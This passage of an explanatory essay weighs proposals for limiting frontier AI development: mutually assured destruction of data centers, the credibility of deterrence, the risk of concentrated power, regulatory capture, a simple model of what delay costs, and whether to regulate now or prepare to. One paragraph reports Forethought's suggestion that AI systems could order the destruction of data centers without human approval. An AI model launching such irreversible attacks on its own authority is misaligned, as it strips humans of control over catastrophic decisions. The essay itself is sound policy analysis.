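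Plan A's solution is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centers in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country detected a breach, it would stop sending its messages and destroy the other's data centers.

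Plan A makes the data centers easy to destroy from the start, because a threat of sabotage fails if countries learn to defend their projects. Carlsmith sees this weakness in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed as an arrangement without a treaty.

Forethought doubts that threatening to attack a cheating country's data centers would work. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, detecting it a few days late could leave too little time to stop it. The country could also copy its models to a safe place before the attack, or send troops to defend the data centers.

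The greatest doubt about Plan A is whether one country would attack if the other cheated. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from striking first. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since it would expect to lose its own data centers in return. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the data centers quickly. By 2040 that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hold back, because the attacks would reduce its compute from about half of America's to a tenth. Each country would be left with the chips it had in storage, which would be split in roughly today's proportions.

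A government that considers the loss of most of its economy a fifth as bad as extinction would carry out the threat only if it thought this would reduce the risk of extinction by more than 20 percentage points. A new president who thought the danger was exaggerated would not carry it out, and the other country would know that. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy.

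The alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. Methods are easier to steal, and the resulting models might reason in ways that people can't read. Forethought still leans toward starting this way, because countries could add chips later if it went badly but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The AI Futures Project considers destroying compute less important for limits in one country, since such limits won't last long.

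### Who gains power

Carlsmith's main worry about international limits is that they would concentrate power. A national regulator can approve or forbid AI projects without running them, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes without building them. Countries that don't trust an international regulator might instead merge their projects into one, or a single country might gain military supremacy and impose limits on the rest. Looking for secret research could also require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than controls on compute.

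Defenders of limits reply that an unchecked race concentrates power too. The AI Futures Project expects that if the winner of a race managed to control its AI, a tiny group of people, or perhaps one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Plan A is meant to prevent this by letting many companies catch up. Forethought objects that the plan would also let China catch up almost fully in compute and completely in methods. If the deal then collapsed, China might win the race that followed, and Forethought fears this would lead to a global dictatorship. Even so, it thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship.

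Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness, and giving the rules an expiry date. An expiry date makes abuse less likely to become permanent, but it can also end a ceiling suddenly.

Within a country, critics suspect that large companies support limits in order to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, which means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable for some limits. If a permit costs $50 million in tests and paperwork, it takes half the budget of a company that spends $100 million a year on research, but only 0.5% of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as several of the bills do, though every exemption is a possible loophole. Other limits help smaller companies:

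| Limit | Who gains ground | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Training ceiling** | Developers behind the leader | They can reach the same ceiling |
| **Equal percentage cap on research compute** | Nobody, at first | Companies cut back to the same share, so the one with the most compute stays ahead |
| **Costly permits** | Large companies | They can spread the cost over more revenue |
| **Any limit in one country** | Developers abroad | They can keep going |
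| **Denial of chips** | Countries that control the supply chain | They decide who may buy |

A government might also use limits against a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers compute caps less open to abuse than judgments about risk, because a cap applies equally to every frontier company and investigators could more easily catch an official who took a bribe to ignore a breach.

Numerical rules can still be abused. Lawmakers can choose a threshold that only one company meets, and prosecutors can choose which breaches to pursue. A cap also treats careful and careless companies alike.

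Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only through a well-defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so poor. He would still give the government this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the dangers of their own work. These arguments lead to a numerical cap for everyday use and a blocking power for emergencies, with published reasons and a right of appeal.

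### What a year of delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, delaying AI even briefly would lead to many deaths.

In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a careful version of this argument, which Carlsmith summarizes. Bostrom considers only people alive today. He assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, and that some of them will die during every year of delay. Delay therefore benefits them only if it reduces the risk from superintelligence fast enough to make up for those deaths. He concludes that they would benefit from a pause of a few years at most. This holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because the value of delay depends roughly on how fast the risk falls.

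A simple model shows why. Let *P* be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers launched it today, *m* the chance of dying from something else during the next year, and *d* the amount by which another year of safety work would reduce *P*. If safe superintelligence ends all other risks, the chances of survival are

launch now: 1 − *P*

wait a year: (1 − *m*)(1 − *P* + *d*)

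so waiting is better if *d* > *m*(1 − *P*) / (1 − *m*).

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so Carlsmith uses 0.75% for *m*. For civilization as a whole, he uses a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, which is about 10% over a century. When *P* is small, the formula gives thresholds of about 0.75 and 0.1 percentage points a year. Carlsmith rounds these to a range of 0.1 to 1 point a year.

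The next table starts with an AI risk of 40%. Its last column assumes that the risk halves every year.

| Whose survival | Yearly risk from other causes | Reduction in AI risk needed in the first year | Years of delay that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody very old or ill | 10% | 6.7 points | 2 |
| An average person | 0.75% | 0.45 points | 5 |
| Civilization | 0.1% | 0.06 points | 8 |

Delay stops being worthwhile when little risk is left to remove. For the average person, this happens after five years, when the AI risk is 1.25% and another year would reduce it by only about 0.6 points. Doubling the initial risk to 80% would add one year to each figure in the last column. The table also shows why people might reasonably disagree about a pause even if they agreed about the danger.

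Nobody has measured *d*, and a year in which safety research achieved nothing would be a pure loss. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of 0.1 to 1 point should be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He also gives great weight to future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. He concludes that if the world could start and stop a pause sensibly, a delay of at least a few years, and possibly many more, would probably be worthwhile.

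Other assumptions could change the answer in either direction. If superintelligence removed only some of the other risks, delay would do less harm. If engineered pandemics became more likely during the pause, delay would do more harm, unless weaker AI helped to prevent them. Carlsmith criticizes people who would pause over an AI risk of 1% without asking how fast that risk was falling, or who would wait for a formal proof of safety.

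Supporters of Plan A argue that a slowdown need not mean giving up the benefits. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, note that the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, anticipates a cure for cancer by 2035. These benefits depend on AI becoming about as powerful as the plan assumes. Alexander admits that he is "wrong about everything" if progress is naturally much slower.

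Alexander gives his own reasons for not going too slowly. Agreements break down. For example, Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, the treaty expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and thinks a secret project using China's share of those missed chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. By ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute, that share would now be about 42,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. The secret project may therefore need less than a decade, especially since Plan A would make everyone's research public.

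### Limit now or prepare to

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend enormous effort on being able to regulate later. They start from four assumptions:

- AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
- Nobody knows what its abilities, benefits and risks will be.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
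- Governments will need years to build the necessary institutions.

Winter and Bullock want governments to recruit experts, gather information and give regulators flexible powers. This would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. They would support almost unlimited spending for even a 5% chance of helping.

They oppose an early ban on AI research and licensing that allows only systems already proven safe. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Rules are also hard to change once people have organized around them. And a ban in democracies might not make catastrophe less likely if authoritarian states continued their research.

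*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an IFP report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), makes a similar case. It proposes 23 measures that would be useful even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. For example, the government would give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, help build a data center whose activities outsiders could fully verify, and work with China on guidelines for rapid AI progress. None of these measures would stop a training run.

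Fist and colleagues propose an "if-then" rule for an actual slowdown. Regulators would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and compute to safety research or to making existing AI more widely available. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

The rule works only if people can agree that a company has crossed a threshold, which could be hard. Fist and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic's tests suggested that the models had started a faster trend in AI capabilities, but in August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached one dangerous milestone, it may already have passed a worse one. Governments may also change their minds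 while they wait.

Suppose a limit would cost society one unit a year. There is a 20% chance that it will prove necessary, and not having it would then cost 100 units. If governments lose the chance to impose it with probability *h* during the next year, waiting saves one unit but has an expected cost of

*h* × 0.2 × 100 = 20*h*

Waiting is better only if *h* is below 5%. A later limit might be better designed, which would justify waiting at a somewhat higher *h*. But Winter and Bullock themselves say that if governments start preparing only when the dangers are unmistakable, the decisive window "will likely have closed".

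A limit can also come too early to be useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, he says, about what can go wrong.

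In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was confident that strict limits would be good once companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that would happen ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought imposing strict limits right away would clearly help, while others saw little or no benefit. All of them supported trying out moderate limits immediately, such as a rule that companies use 5–20% of their compute for published safety research. A trial would give officials practice and set a precedent. Winter and Bullock worry about setting precedents because a badly designed rule may be as hard to remove as a good one.

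California's SB 27 imposes limits first and adds independent checks 18 months later. Winter and Bullock would instead build the capacity to check before imposing a limit, but if Kokotajlo's forecast for May 2027 is right, there isn't time for that.
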